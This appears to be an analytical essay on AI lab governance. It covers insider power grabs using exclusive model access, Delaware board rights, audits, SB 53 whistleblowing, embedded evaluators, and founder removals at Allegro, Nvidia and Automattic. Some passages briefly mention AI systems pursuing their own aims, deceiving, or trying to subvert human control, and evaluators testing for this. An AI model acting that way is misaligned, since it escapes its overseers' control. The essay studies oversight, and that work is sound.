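Exclusive access to a lab's best model can be dangerous even if nobody tampers with the model. A lab has its best model before its customers do, and a few insiders might keep it to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. Their advantage would be greater the longer they kept it and the further it exceeded everyone else's models.

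Davidson and colleagues propose that labs write rules against helping anyone seize power, build those rules into the models, and apply them to their own executives. They also recommend that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. They want labs to tell more people what their best systems can do and share access to them, so that no small group has a monopoly. They say governments should oversee the leading labs, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy critical systems from several suppliers.

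The most obvious objection is that the argument is speculative. A coup would require AI that can replace people across many kinds of work, as well as a way to use or neutralise physical force. Impressive results on isolated tasks don't establish that a company's leader could carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues reply that labs and governments have to prepare before such systems exist, because a leader who already has them can block new limits.

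Human staff may also be a less reliable check than the argument requires. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman. But people who would follow a popular leader to another employer might still refuse to help him break the law, and seizing power takes the cooperation of far more people than one company employs.

The safeguards could create dangers too. Sharing a powerful model more widely gives more people a chance to misuse it. Government oversight may strengthen a head of state who is a greater threat than any chief executive. Some people think that AI systems acting against everyone's wishes are the bigger problem, and that work on human coups could distract from it. But the two dangers overlap, because a leader who uses AI to take power has to trust it with a great deal and may remove anyone who could notice it pursuing its own aims.

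A dominant chief executive could dismantle the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think one leader could not remove some measures, such as government oversight. Others might at least prevent an easy opportunity that would tempt someone who had not planned to seize power.

A chief executive's bad temper or preference for deciding alone is a poor guide to how much danger they pose to the public. A bully whose engineers can all resign may be less of a threat than a courteous executive with exclusive use of a powerful and obedient model. In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated the directors by threatening to leave. That threat would have had little effect if AI systems had been doing most of the work, and the winner might have been whoever could give those systems instructions.

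### An unannounced release

At a hypothetical Delaware lab, the bylaws let the chief executive run the business, and the board has never required its approval for new models. The head of safety asks for two more weeks to test whether the latest model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The chief executive reads the request, decides the risk is small and releases the model the next day. The directors find out from the news. Customers like the model, and nobody reports any harm.

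The chief executive has probably broken no duty. Under the Disney ruling, they didn't need permission, because neither the company's rules nor the board's orders required it. Their defense is weakest on the head of safety's request, which the board would surely have wanted to know about. But an officer may deal with a red flag instead of reporting it, and the chief executive can say that they considered the warning and rejected it. A shareholder would have to show that the chief executive consciously ignored it.

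Directors of an AI lab may face legal problems themselves if they have no regular way of hearing about safety. Their board would resemble that of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, since safety is arguably as critical to an AI lab as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. However, Delaware's courts have mostly applied the oversight duty to lawbreaking, and a risky release may be legal.

Whether the board still works depends largely on what happens after the directors read the news. Suppose they call the head of safety, hear about the request and order the company to switch off the model's riskiest features until the tests are finished. If the head of safety speaks freely and the features are off by evening, the board learned late but can still govern. If the head of safety says the chief executive must approve every answer, or the features stay on, management has deprived the board of the information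 or control it needs to govern.

The danger to outsiders depends mainly on how much the model helps attackers and who can use it, so a unanimous vote by well-informed directors would not make the model safer. By releasing the model, the chief executive has even reduced one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe, because a small group inside the lab no longer has exclusive access to it.

Changing one fact at a time can alter the answer under one standard and leave another untouched.

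| Change to the story | Did the chief executive break a duty? | Does the board still work? | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board had ordered that no model go out without its approval | Very probably | Not on this decision, because the chief executive disobeyed it | The same |
| A director asked about testing, and the chief executive knowingly answered that it was complete | Very probably | Not on this decision, because it could not learn the truth | The same |
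| The directors knew about the request and freely voted for release | Probably not | Yes | The same |
| The chief executive secretly keeps the model for a few allies instead of releasing it | Unclear; it depends on their purpose and the board's orders | No, because the directors don't know the model exists | Possibly much greater |

A secret model is the hardest case for directors to detect because there is no public launch. If the board had a standing order to be told about every major new model, released or not, a chief executive who withheld one would at least be disobeying the board. Directors would still need a way to find out that the order had been ignored.

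## How can a board find out what management is not telling it?

A board that suspects management is withholding information first needs evidence. Without it, directors can't tell whether management concealed a decision or the board never asked about it, and they will struggle to justify their response to staff and investors. They can get evidence in several ways, though management can delay or weaken most of them.

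### Company records

Any director of a Delaware company may inspect its books and records under section 220(d) of the state's corporation law. The director's purpose must be reasonably related to being a director, but the right is broader than a stockholder's, as Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) explains. Each director holds this right individually, so a lone dissenter doesn't need the majority's permission.

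If management refuses a director's request for information, the director has to go to court, which takes time and turns a question into an open dispute. The company normally has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, but an evasive director can lose that advantage. In one Delaware case, a director refused to answer questions about a state investigation into Medicaid fraud at the company. The judicial officer recommended making the director prove that his main purpose was proper, and the director proved it.

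A director's request for records also has to be specific. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* draws this lesson from a 2016 case and warns directors not to demand "all communications" when that could include routine daily exchanges. Management would find it much harder to refuse a request for a model's signed approvals and test reports. But executives who settle things by phone may leave no records to inspect.

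Directors are also entitled to whatever the other directors receive, including legal advice. In 2013 Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, asked whether the company was planning a transaction and was told it was not. On 29 March he learned that the board would meet the next day to approve a deal transferring a Miami hotel and a subsidiary to investors controlled by another director. By that night he had received more than 460 pages of documents. The other directors approved the deal over his objection, and when he sued, they tried to withhold the company's legal advice from him.

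Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, ruled that a company can't choose which directors get information, because all directors are joint clients of the lawyers who advise the board. This holds unless a director agreed in advance to receive less, the board openly appoints a special committee with its own lawyers, or a director is so clearly opposed to the company that he can no longer expect its lawyers to be acting for him. Kalisman, a director, lost his right to new legal advice about the deal on 30 March, when the other directors openly excluded him. Laster refused to set an earlier date because they had misled Kalisman until then.

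Management has even less power to withhold legal advice. In a 2020 case about WeWork's parent company, the Delaware judge Andre Bouchard held that managers cannot on their own deny a director the company's privileged information. A chief executive who says legal advice is too sensitive for directors therefore needs the board's support to withhold it.

The same rule can help a chief executive who sits on the board, because they are also a joint client. If the other directors ask the company's lawyers about dismissing the chief executive, the chief executive may be entitled to see the answer. Directors who want confidential advice are safer if they openly form a committee and hire separate lawyers. In a dispute at an entertainment company described on Mondaq, such a committee opposed giving legal advice to directors associated with the controlling stockholder. The judge confirmed that a director's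 access can end once their interests conflict sharply enough with the company's.

### People other than the chief executive

Documents rarely explain why somebody made a decision, so directors also need to talk to people without the chief executive listening. The simplest start is for outside directors to meet alone at every board meeting. The New York Stock Exchange requires regular meetings of this kind at its listed companies, but an unlisted lab has to adopt the practice itself. If the meetings are routine, holding one doesn't warn the chief executive that anything is wrong. However, a chief executive who chairs the board can still let the main agenda overrun until no time is left for the private meeting, and directors who have all read the same briefing papers will have the same gaps in their knowledge.

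Directors can learn some of what management leaves out by meeting the heads of finance, legal, security and safety separately. Comparing their answers may reveal more than any single answer. For example, if the head of finance describes the computing bill for a large training run and the head of safety has never heard of the model, the directors have a discrepancy to investigate. Such comparisons are one of the few ways they might discover a model that the chief executive has kept secret.

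Senior executives usually owe their jobs and pay to the chief executive, who may expect to hear what they tell directors. They will speak more freely if the chief executive can't dismiss them or cut their pay without the board's approval. Directors should ask questions without giving instructions, or staff will soon be taking orders from both the board and the chief executive.

The general counsel's client is the company, but day to day the general counsel answers to the chief executive. A board therefore needs a lawyer it can hire and dismiss itself. It may also need a few engineers of its own, because an outside director could read a test report without noticing that the lab had tested an earlier version of the model. At US-listed companies, the audit committee has a legal right to hire advisers at the company's expense. An unlisted lab's board should approve a budget for advisers before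 any dispute starts, since a chief executive who controls payments can stall their work. Even with that budget, the board's engineers may avoid making enemies at the lab if they hope to return to ordinary jobs there.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors check routinely, so they can find problems that nobody has mentioned and that directors would not know to ask about. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, urges labs to adopt internal audit, which is standard at banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board and stay independent of the managers they check. For example, a risk officer might tell directors that a model passed its tests for dangerous abilities. An auditor would examine how the lab chose those tests and whether the people who built the model also judged the results, then tell directors how far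 to trust the report.

Schuett suggests that internal auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a lab follows its own safety policy. Staff could also take concerns to the auditors in confidence. When he wrote, no frontier lab appeared to have an internal audit team. He says it is difficult to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's dispute with Altman.

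*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers what the auditors should examine and how often. Checking who approved a release or overrode an objection takes relatively few resources, mostly interviews and documents. But auditors can miss technical failures when the paperwork is good. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures, yet it left known weaknesses unrepaired, and hackers exploited them in 2017.

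Annual audits are too slow for much of a lab's work. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. They also recommend unscheduled reviews, for example when a lab has released a model without the required safety approval. These reviews take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance, so they are better for finding out what happened than for stopping a release.

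The board approves the audit plan, which makes it hard for a chief executive to veto an audit openly, but Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Directors can reduce that influence by choosing the chief auditor and setting the audit team's pay themselves. Schuett also warns that few people know both auditing and AI.

### Anonymous reports under California law

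SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, gives some employees a route to the board. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to set up a process for anonymous reports (California, 2025, Labor Code section 1107.1). Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can use the process to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee monthly, and it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

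If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company must still share the report with the other directors. It doesn't have to share the report with the accused, but the law doesn't forbid it from doing so. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that an executive who might be the subject of a complaint could run the reporting channel, which would deter people from using it. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify people who use the channel.

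SB 53 also covers fewer dangers than a board would want to hear about. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't cover misleading the board about a smaller danger by itself. It does cover a skipped review if the lab's published safety framework required one, because breaking that framework violates the law.

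Employees who sue over retaliation need only show that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But LawAI points out that someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause cannot bring this claim, that contractors have no protection, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000.

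Directors can do more than the law requires. They could have every report go immediately to the chief auditor or an independent director, since a report filed just after a quarterly update could otherwise take nearly three months to reach them. They could also open the reporting channel to contractors, accept any concern that someone is misleading the board, and forbid attempts to identify the people who use the channel.

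### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers work inside the companies to assess their models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's staff received company equipment and workspace.

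In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is spending six weeks on OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI had not kept that promise.

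It is unclear whether the evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic report to the directors or to management. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises insights "to the company and to the public", but "the company" could mean either group. METR publishes its findings on Anthropic, so Anthropic's directors can read at least what the public can.

The public version of an outside assessment may leave out what directors most need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to give a UK parliamentary committee the unredacted report, and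 accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

Anthropic's fear of helping competitors doesn't justify keeping the evidence from its own directors. The directors could demand the unredacted report under their ordinary right to company information, and ask to meet METR without management. OpenAI's directors could do the same. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would help directors see what Apollo could not examine.

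These arrangements are voluntary, and the evaluators assess models and safeguards, not whether the chief executive is candid with the board. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that no California law yet requires labs to accept an audit, although in September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on embedded auditors. If the state requires such auditors, it could also require them to report to directors.

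### Running an investigation

When the evidence implicates the chief executive, the board can appoint a special committee of independent directors to investigate. This takes a board vote, so a chief executive with enough allies can block the committee or influence who sits on it. The board's resolution should list the allegations, provide money for separate lawyers, and order staff to cooperate and keep their documents. Neither the committee's members nor its lawyers should owe their positions to anyone under investigation. The committee can't force former employees or outside partners to talk. It should let the accused respond to the evidence before it reaches conclusions.

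Even in a thorough investigation, a committee that asks only whether the chief executive has to be removed may never decide whether the chief executive misled anyone. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, for instance, had no findings on individual allegations.

Lawyers often advise against publishing the full report of an investigation. The company might lose the confidentiality of its legal advice, the accused might sue for defamation, and readers might work out who the witnesses were. Staff will also say less if they expect to see their words in a newspaper. But if the report stays secret, outsiders have to trust a summary written by people with an interest in the outcome. Uber published only the recommendations from Eric Holder's 2017 investigation, so readers learned what the company planned to change but little about who had done what.

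A reasonable compromise is for the committee to give the full written report to every director who is not under investigation and to publish a finding on each allegation with the accused person's reply. The published version can omit witnesses' names and details that would help attackers. The committee should announce this plan at the start, because once the findings are known, someone will have a reason to suppress them.

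### Checking a report of a skipped safety review

Suppose an engineer tells a director that the lab released a model in March without the safety review its policy requires. The engineer has heard that the chief executive told colleagues the legal department had waived the review. Murati said Altman made a similar claim at OpenAI.

The director first asks what the engineer saw firsthand and what came from other people. She keeps the engineer's name out of her notes and emails but doesn't promise that nobody will guess it. Then she reads the safety policy, which she can do without alerting anyone. If the policy exempts minor updates and the March model was one, she may have her answer.

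Next she needs records. Asking only about March would cast suspicion on the few people who worked on that release, so she asks for the same three items for every model released in the past year: the signed approval, the release time and any written exception. If eight people knew about the March review and 80 worked on that year's releases, the chief executive has ten times as many possible sources to consider. The request is also specific enough to satisfy a court. Ideally the chief auditor makes the request as part of a routine check and copies the release system's logs before interviewing anyone.

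The auditor then interviews people one at a time, starting with those who have the least to lose: first the person who keeps the review group's records, then the group's members, the head of legal and the executive in charge of the release. The auditor asks each of them open questions about several models, such as which ones they reviewed, who decided that a model didn't need review, and how they learned of that decision. The auditor also asks the head of legal whether the department has ever advised that a model could skip review, but doesn't mention what the chief executive reportedly said.

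The auditor or a committee questions the chief executive last, when it can show them the records and ask what they knew, who told them and what they told the board.

| What the auditor finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| An approval dated before the release | The story is probably wrong, unless someone backdated the approval or it covers an earlier version |
| A written exception from someone with authority to grant it | The lab skipped the review with permission, and the board may want to change who can give it |
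| No approval, but reviewers separately remember assessing the model | The lab probably kept poor records |
| No approval, and no reviewer saw the model | The lab skipped the review, but the auditor still has to find out who decided this |
| The head of legal denies waiving the review, and messages show the chief executive saying otherwise | The chief executive's statement was probably false, but they may have misunderstood the advice |

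If the last finding is right, the next thing to look for is any message in which the legal department told the chief executive that the review was still necessary. If one was sent before the chief executive's statement, the statement is much less likely to have been an innocent mistake.

The board doesn't have to wait for these answers if the model could be dangerous. It can order a new review of every model in use without explaining why. But if the engineer is the only person who could have known, even a broad request may expose them. The director should warn the engineer before going any further and, if the danger to the public is too serious to ignore, arrange whatever protection the board can offer.

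## How can a board limit or remove a chief executive?

A board that learns its chief executive skipped a safety review, or lied about one, can respond with anything from a private letter to a dismissal, which could lead the company's staff to quit. Most of these options need only a majority vote of the directors. But a founder who controls the shareholder vote can replace those directors, so a board should work out who could remove it before doing anything the founder will resent.

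### Limits on a chief executive who stays

The mildest step is to put the board's expectations in writing. Directors might require the chief executive to tell them about every new model before its release, and to correct any false statement to the board within a day of discovering it. Under the Disney ruling, this gives the chief executive an express instruction to obey. Writing down the expectations takes little effort, but directors who overlook the first breach will find them harder to enforce later.

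A board can also tie part of the chief executive's pay to following such rules. This works better on a hired manager than on a rich founder. Nvidia's Jensen Huang held 3.58% of its shares in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026). If the company is worth $4 trillion, his stake is worth about $143 billion, and losing a $50 million bonus would cost him about as much as a 0.035% fall in the share price.

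Reserved matters, which are decisions that need the board's approval, go further because they take power away from the chief executive. They can include releasing a model, signing a large computing contract or starting a training run above a certain size. The rules need careful drafting. A limit of $500 million per contract doesn't stop the chief executive from signing ten contracts for $100 million each, so the limit should also cover the total committed over a year. A rule about "releases" doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally. The board should also tell major suppliers about the limits, because a contract may bind the company if the supplier reasonably believed the chief executive had authority to sign it. The main drawback is delay. A board that meets every two months would hold up a fast-moving lab, so it needs a small committee that can answer within a day or two.

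An independent chair controls the board's agenda in place of the chief executive and can usually call a meeting. Nvidia had no chair until 12 November 2026, when it announced Huang's resignation and appointed the venture investor Harvey Jones as chair. Appointing a chair normally takes only a board vote, but taking the title from a founder who already holds it is a public demotion.

The heads of safety, audit and legal can report to the board instead of the chief executive. The board then also has to control their pay, budgets and dismissal. Nvidia is creating a chief compliance officer role that will report to a board committee. The chief executive might stop inviting these executives to the meetings where decisions are made, which would leave the board with independent sources who know less than before.

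Shared leadership gives part of the chief executive's job to someone else, such as a co-chief executive or a president with authority over safety and releases. The board itself has to define who is responsible for what, or the chief executive may treat the second leader as an assistant. Staff can play the two leaders off against each other, and decisions that need both will take longer. But the board gets a possible successor whom the staff already know.

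### Suspension

A board can put the chief executive on leave while it investigates. This suits a serious accusation because the directors can act before deciding whether it is true.

Suspension still requires a good deal of preparation. The board needs someone ready to run the company immediately. It also needs to cut off the chief executive's access to company systems, including the channels for addressing staff, while letting them see the documents they need to answer the accusations. Their employment contract may let them resign over the suspension and collect severance pay. A suspended chief executive who is also a director normally keeps that seat and vote, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove one another. If the investigation drags on, the company may get used to someone else running it, and the suspension may become a dismissal without anyone having decided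 on one.

### Dismissing a founder without warning

Directors who plan to dismiss a founder often want to keep the plan secret until the vote. Delaware's courts allow this to some extent, even when the founder holds a majority of the shares.

Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro Development, a Dallas company that makes software for energy traders, and was its majority stockholder and chief executive from 1984. The company began missing its financial projections in 2007, according to Potter Anderson's *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp*. The other directors privately discussed replacing him, and they dismissed him without warning at a regular board meeting on 1 November 2012.

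Klaassen cooperated at first. Quimbee's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp* recounts that he offered to help his successor, Raymond Hood, negotiated over a consulting contract and accepted seats on two board committees. On one of them, he commented on Hood's employment agreement. In June 2013 he tried to take the job back. He argued that the directors should have given him notice, and he claimed the power to remove two of them and elect three new ones.

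In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of Allegro's chief executive, Klaassen. The court held that the dismissal was at most "voidable", meaning that a court could have cancelled it if Klaassen had objected in time. He had accepted his removal by helping with the handover, so he could no longer challenge it. A void dismissal would have had no effect, whatever he did afterwards.

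A board can therefore dismiss its chief executive at a regular meeting without announcing the vote in advance. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* draws on the case to warn directors to pay attention to the difference between regular and special meetings and to avoid deception. Directors are normally entitled to notice of a special meeting, so a board that calls one to surprise a founder takes a greater legal risk.

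In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), by contrast, a Delaware judge ruled against the board. Joseph Adlerstein, the founder and chief executive of SpectruMedix, a struggling maker of laboratory instruments, held most of the votes. Two other directors secretly arranged for an outside investor to buy new shares that would carry a majority of the votes. In July 2001 they approved the sale and dismissed Adlerstein at the same meeting. The judge cancelled both decisions because Adlerstein could have removed the directors beforehand if he had known their plan.

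Klaassen lost his job but kept his shares, whereas the directors of SpectruMedix also took away the voting control that Adlerstein could have used against them. Klaassen had also waited seven months to challenge his removal and had helped his successor. The justices in his case disapproved of deceiving a director, and they overruled *Adlerstein* only to the extent that it treated a board decision made through such deception as void rather than voidable. A founder with a majority of the votes who objects immediately might still win.

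Klaassen's majority also gave him less control than it seemed. A stockholders' agreement guaranteed investors certain seats on Allegro's board, according to Delaware Litigation's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp* (2014). Investors in an AI lab could ask for the same protection when they invest. It would serve the board better than surprise, because it still works after the founder learns of the board's plans.

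### Controllers who fight back

Sometimes a founder resigns as chief executive but keeps voting control. Conrad Black controlled Hollinger International, which published the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*, through a parent company with about 30% of the shares and 73% of the votes. In 2003 a special committee found that Hollinger International had paid about $32 million to Black, his associates and the parent company without proper authorisation. Black remained chairman but agreed to resign as chief executive, repay his part and lead an effort to sell the company or its newspapers for the benefit of all its shareholders.

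Black then secretly negotiated to sell Hollinger's parent company to the Barclay brothers, two British businessmen, and misled his fellow directors about it. When they resisted, the parent used its votes to rewrite Hollinger's bylaws so that the board could decide nothing important without Black's consent. In *Hollinger v. Black* (2004), the Delaware judge Leo Strine struck down the new bylaws and blocked the sale. He accepted that controlling shareholders may usually vote and sell as they like, but found that Black had broken his agreement and his duty of loyalty, and was using the votes to carry through that wrongdoing.

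In 2018, the Redstone family's company, National Amusements, held about 80% of the votes at CBS with about a tenth of the equity. That May, a committee of independent CBS directors feared that National Amusements would force a merger with Viacom, which it also controlled. To prevent this, the committee proposed giving every shareholder extra voting shares, which would have cut National Amusements to about a fifth of the votes without reducing its share of the profits.

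CBS's directors asked Bouchard, the judge in the WeWork case, to stop National Amusements from interfering before they could vote on their plan. He refused, because a controlling shareholder is generally entitled to protect its control. National Amusements had changed the bylaws so that such a plan needed the support of 90% of the directors. The board approved the plan anyway, by 11 votes to 3, but made it conditional on the court's permission. The board dropped the plan in a settlement that September, before any final ruling, and CBS merged with Viacom the following year.

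Black's directors had proof of deceit and a signed agreement, while CBS's directors only feared what might happen. A lab's board should therefore not count on diluting a founder who holds supervoting shares. It would do better to get the founder's promises in writing while relations are still good, since a judge can enforce the agreement if the founder breaks it.

### When the directors lack the votes

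Directors who can't win a vote can resign and say why. If a director of a US-listed company leaves over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. An unlisted lab has no such duty, so its directors would have to publish their reasons themselves. Departing directors must still keep confidences, so a resignation letter should say what the director asked for and what management refused, but leave out technical secrets and legal advice.

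A director who resigns loses their vote and their right to inspect company records, and the founder may fill the seat with an ally. But a private threat to resign by a certain date can win a concession, especially if several directors make it together.

A director can also approach a regulator. Under California's SB 53, members of the public as well as companies can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Securities regulators can investigate a company that misleads its investors. Regulators can do little about a chief executive who is merely overbearing. Directors need their own lawyer before approaching a regulator, because SB 53 protects employees, but not outside directors, from retaliation, and the company might sue over the disclosure.

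### Nvidia reverses itself in eleven days

In autumn 2026, the boards of two companies that are not AI labs, Nvidia and Automattic, tried to remove their founders. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI labs use to train their models, and Automattic runs web-publishing businesses such as WordPress.com.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* that Huang was Nvidia's largest individual shareholder but could not decide who sat on the board, because every share had one vote. At SpaceX, by contrast, nobody can remove Musk without his votes.

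On 8 November, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The reports concerned an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. The directors said they had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe the affair had compromised national security or company secrets. Huang told staff the same day that he had been unfaithful to his wife and would cooperate fully. The independent directors then hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to investigate.

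On 12 November the company announced that Huang had resigned and gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while the board began looking for a permanent one. AppleInsider's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in disgrace* (2026) reported that the directors had been about to vote him out, but the company called his resignation voluntary. The shares fell by at least 12% at the opening but recovered most of the loss by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

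Five days later Huang apologised publicly for "serious mistakes in my personal life" and offered to come back. Within hours Jones, the new chair, told analysts that Huang had left after the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, and that the board did not intend to reinstate him (Hanson, 2026, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback Hours After He Offers*). He refused to take questions about it. On the same day Nvidia announced record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, all earned under Huang and more than double the figure a year earlier.

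The board held out for six more days. Nvidia's shares fell sharply, as did those of other AI companies, while Musk and many other technology founders lobbied for Huang, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that President Trump publicly called for Huang's return on 22 November. The directors reinstated him the next morning, and by midday Nvidia's shares had risen about 34%.

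Trump said he had "convinced" the board. Nvidia said that a series of meetings with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candour and ability to lead, and that input from senior US officials had made them confident his return posed no security risk. Both accounts may be true, but the company did not explain what the directors learned in those six days. The board accepted Huang's resignation and then reversed it, both times before its own investigation had finished.

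Governance experts told CBS News that the reversal undermined the directors' credibility, and one saw a "lack of courage" (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026). In the directors' defence, they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and should correct a decision they come to think is wrong. That defence would be stronger if the investigators had cleared Huang first.

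The directors did keep some limits. Jones remains chair, the new compliance chief will report to a board committee, and independent directors now oversee export controls and national security. Huang's position is still uncertain. 程 (2026) reports in *黄仁勋，硅谷最后的古典CEO，站在二次出局路口* that Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% after he appeared at a hearing on 3 December, and that traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave him a 50% chance of losing the job again by the end of 2027.

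*The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* (Whitehead and Nash, 2026), published four days after he resigned, said Nvidia's equal voting rights made Huang accountable to an independent board. His return suggests that equal votes alone are not enough to ensure that accountability. He held less than 4% of the votes but got his job back through informal control, because investors and much of the industry thought Nvidia needed him.

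### Thirty-three hours at Automattic

On 9 September the six-member board of Automattic voted to put Matt Mullenweg, its founder and chief executive, on paid leave. Mullenweg announced the leave to employees on Slack, writing that he had voted against it and that a colleague had "conspired" with three directors "behind my back". Within 33 hours he was running the company again, and the three directors, the chief financial officer and the chief legal officer had gone (Roytburg, 2026, *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*).

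No director has publicly explained the vote, and Mullenweg has also declined to discuss the reasons for it. Roytburg links the dispute to Mullenweg's legal fight with WP Engine, which sells hosting for WordPress sites. WP Engine accuses Automattic and Mullenweg of attempted extortion and antitrust violations, and Automattic has countersued over trademarks. Disagreement over the fight has led 159 employees to leave. WP Engine also finds it implausible that Automattic lost devices holding messages WP Engine had requested, although in October the judge was leaning against the penalty WP Engine wanted. Directors could reasonably worry about any of this, but nobody has published evidence that it caused the vote.

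The votes are just as unclear. Three directors are only half of a six-member board, so if nobody else supported the leave, it probably passed because another director was absent. Delaware law lets majority shareholders remove directors by signing a written consent, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. A founder with enough votes could therefore reverse a suspension within hours. Mullenweg has not said whether he did this. A person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic told Roytburg they had learned of the vote from the news and still didn't understand how Mullenweg reversed it.

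The directors left Mullenweg able to write to all staff, so employees heard his version first and never heard the directors' version.

### What makes a removal last

The removal of a chief executive fails if someone who can reverse it wants to. That may be a shareholder who can replace the directors, a judge who can cancel the board's vote, or employees and investors who can keep the company from operating without the chief executive. The board has to deal with each of them, which leads to five conditions for a successful removal.

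To remove a founder as chief executive, directors need a majority at a properly called meeting, and they need to know that the founder cannot replace them the next day. They also need documented grounds, which can persuade a judge or an investor and help the directors hold firm when the founder's supporters attack them. They need a successor who has agreed, preferably in writing, to take the job and defend the decision, and investors and senior staff who are ready to carry on after the removal. Finally, they need to explain the decision publicly the same day, before the founder and the press offer their own explanations.

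| Condition | Allegro, 2012 | Nvidia, 2026 | Automattic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | The founder had a majority of the shares, but investors had guaranteed board seats | The founder had under 4% | Unclear |
| Documented grounds | Years of missed projections | A code-of-conduct breach, with the investigation unfinished | None made public |
| Willing successor | Yes, and the founder helped him | Interim only | Unclear |
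| Prepared investors | Investors had seats on the board | The shares fell by at least 12% at the opening | At least one learned from the news |
| Public explanation | Less important at a small private company | None at first, then one sentence | None |
| Outcome | The dismissal lasted | Reversed after 11 days | Reversed after 33 hours |

Three cases are too few to show that every condition is necessary, and Allegro, a software company in Dallas, faced far less public attention than Nvidia. Uber's investors were able to remove Travis Kalanick without a permanent successor in place because five major shareholders had already united against him. OpenAI's directors had the votes in 2023 but met almost none of the other conditions. A company that depends on a few hundred researchers who can leave at any time probably needs its staff's support more than Allegro did.

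The more people the directors prepare, the more likely it is that one of them will tell the founder. If each person they consult has an independent 5% chance of leaking the plan, the chance that it leaks is 14% with three people, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. A founder who hears about it can rally staff, call investors, delete messages or replace the board before it meets. OpenAI's directors had this danger in mind, and they might never have reached a vote if they had consulted Microsoft and the senior researchers.

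Directors most want to keep a plan to remove a founder secret when the founder has enough votes to replace the board, but secrecy helps least in that case. The founder will still have those votes after the meeting, so surprise only delays the reversal of the board's decision unless an agreement or a court protects the directors' seats. A founder without those votes can use a warning to organise support but cannot stop the board from voting.

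Directors can also limit what they reveal and when. They should preserve the evidence before they talk to anyone. Then they need to tell the successor, their own lawyer and perhaps the one or two investors whose opposition would defeat the removal. At a listed company, those investors must agree to keep the news secret and not to trade on it. Everyone else can hear within an hour of the removal, from letters written in advance and from a successor who is ready to answer questions. Months earlier, the directors can ask senior staff in general terms how the company would manage if the chief executive were suddenly unavailable. Every board should have a plan for that, so the question need not alarm anyone.

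If the successor refuses or a crucial investor objects, the directors know before the vote that the removal would probably fail. They can still reserve the most dangerous decisions for themselves, take over the reporting lines and appoint a second leader. The board doesn't need to keep these steps secret, and within a year they might produce the evidence and the successor it lacked.

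## What could OpenAI's board do today?

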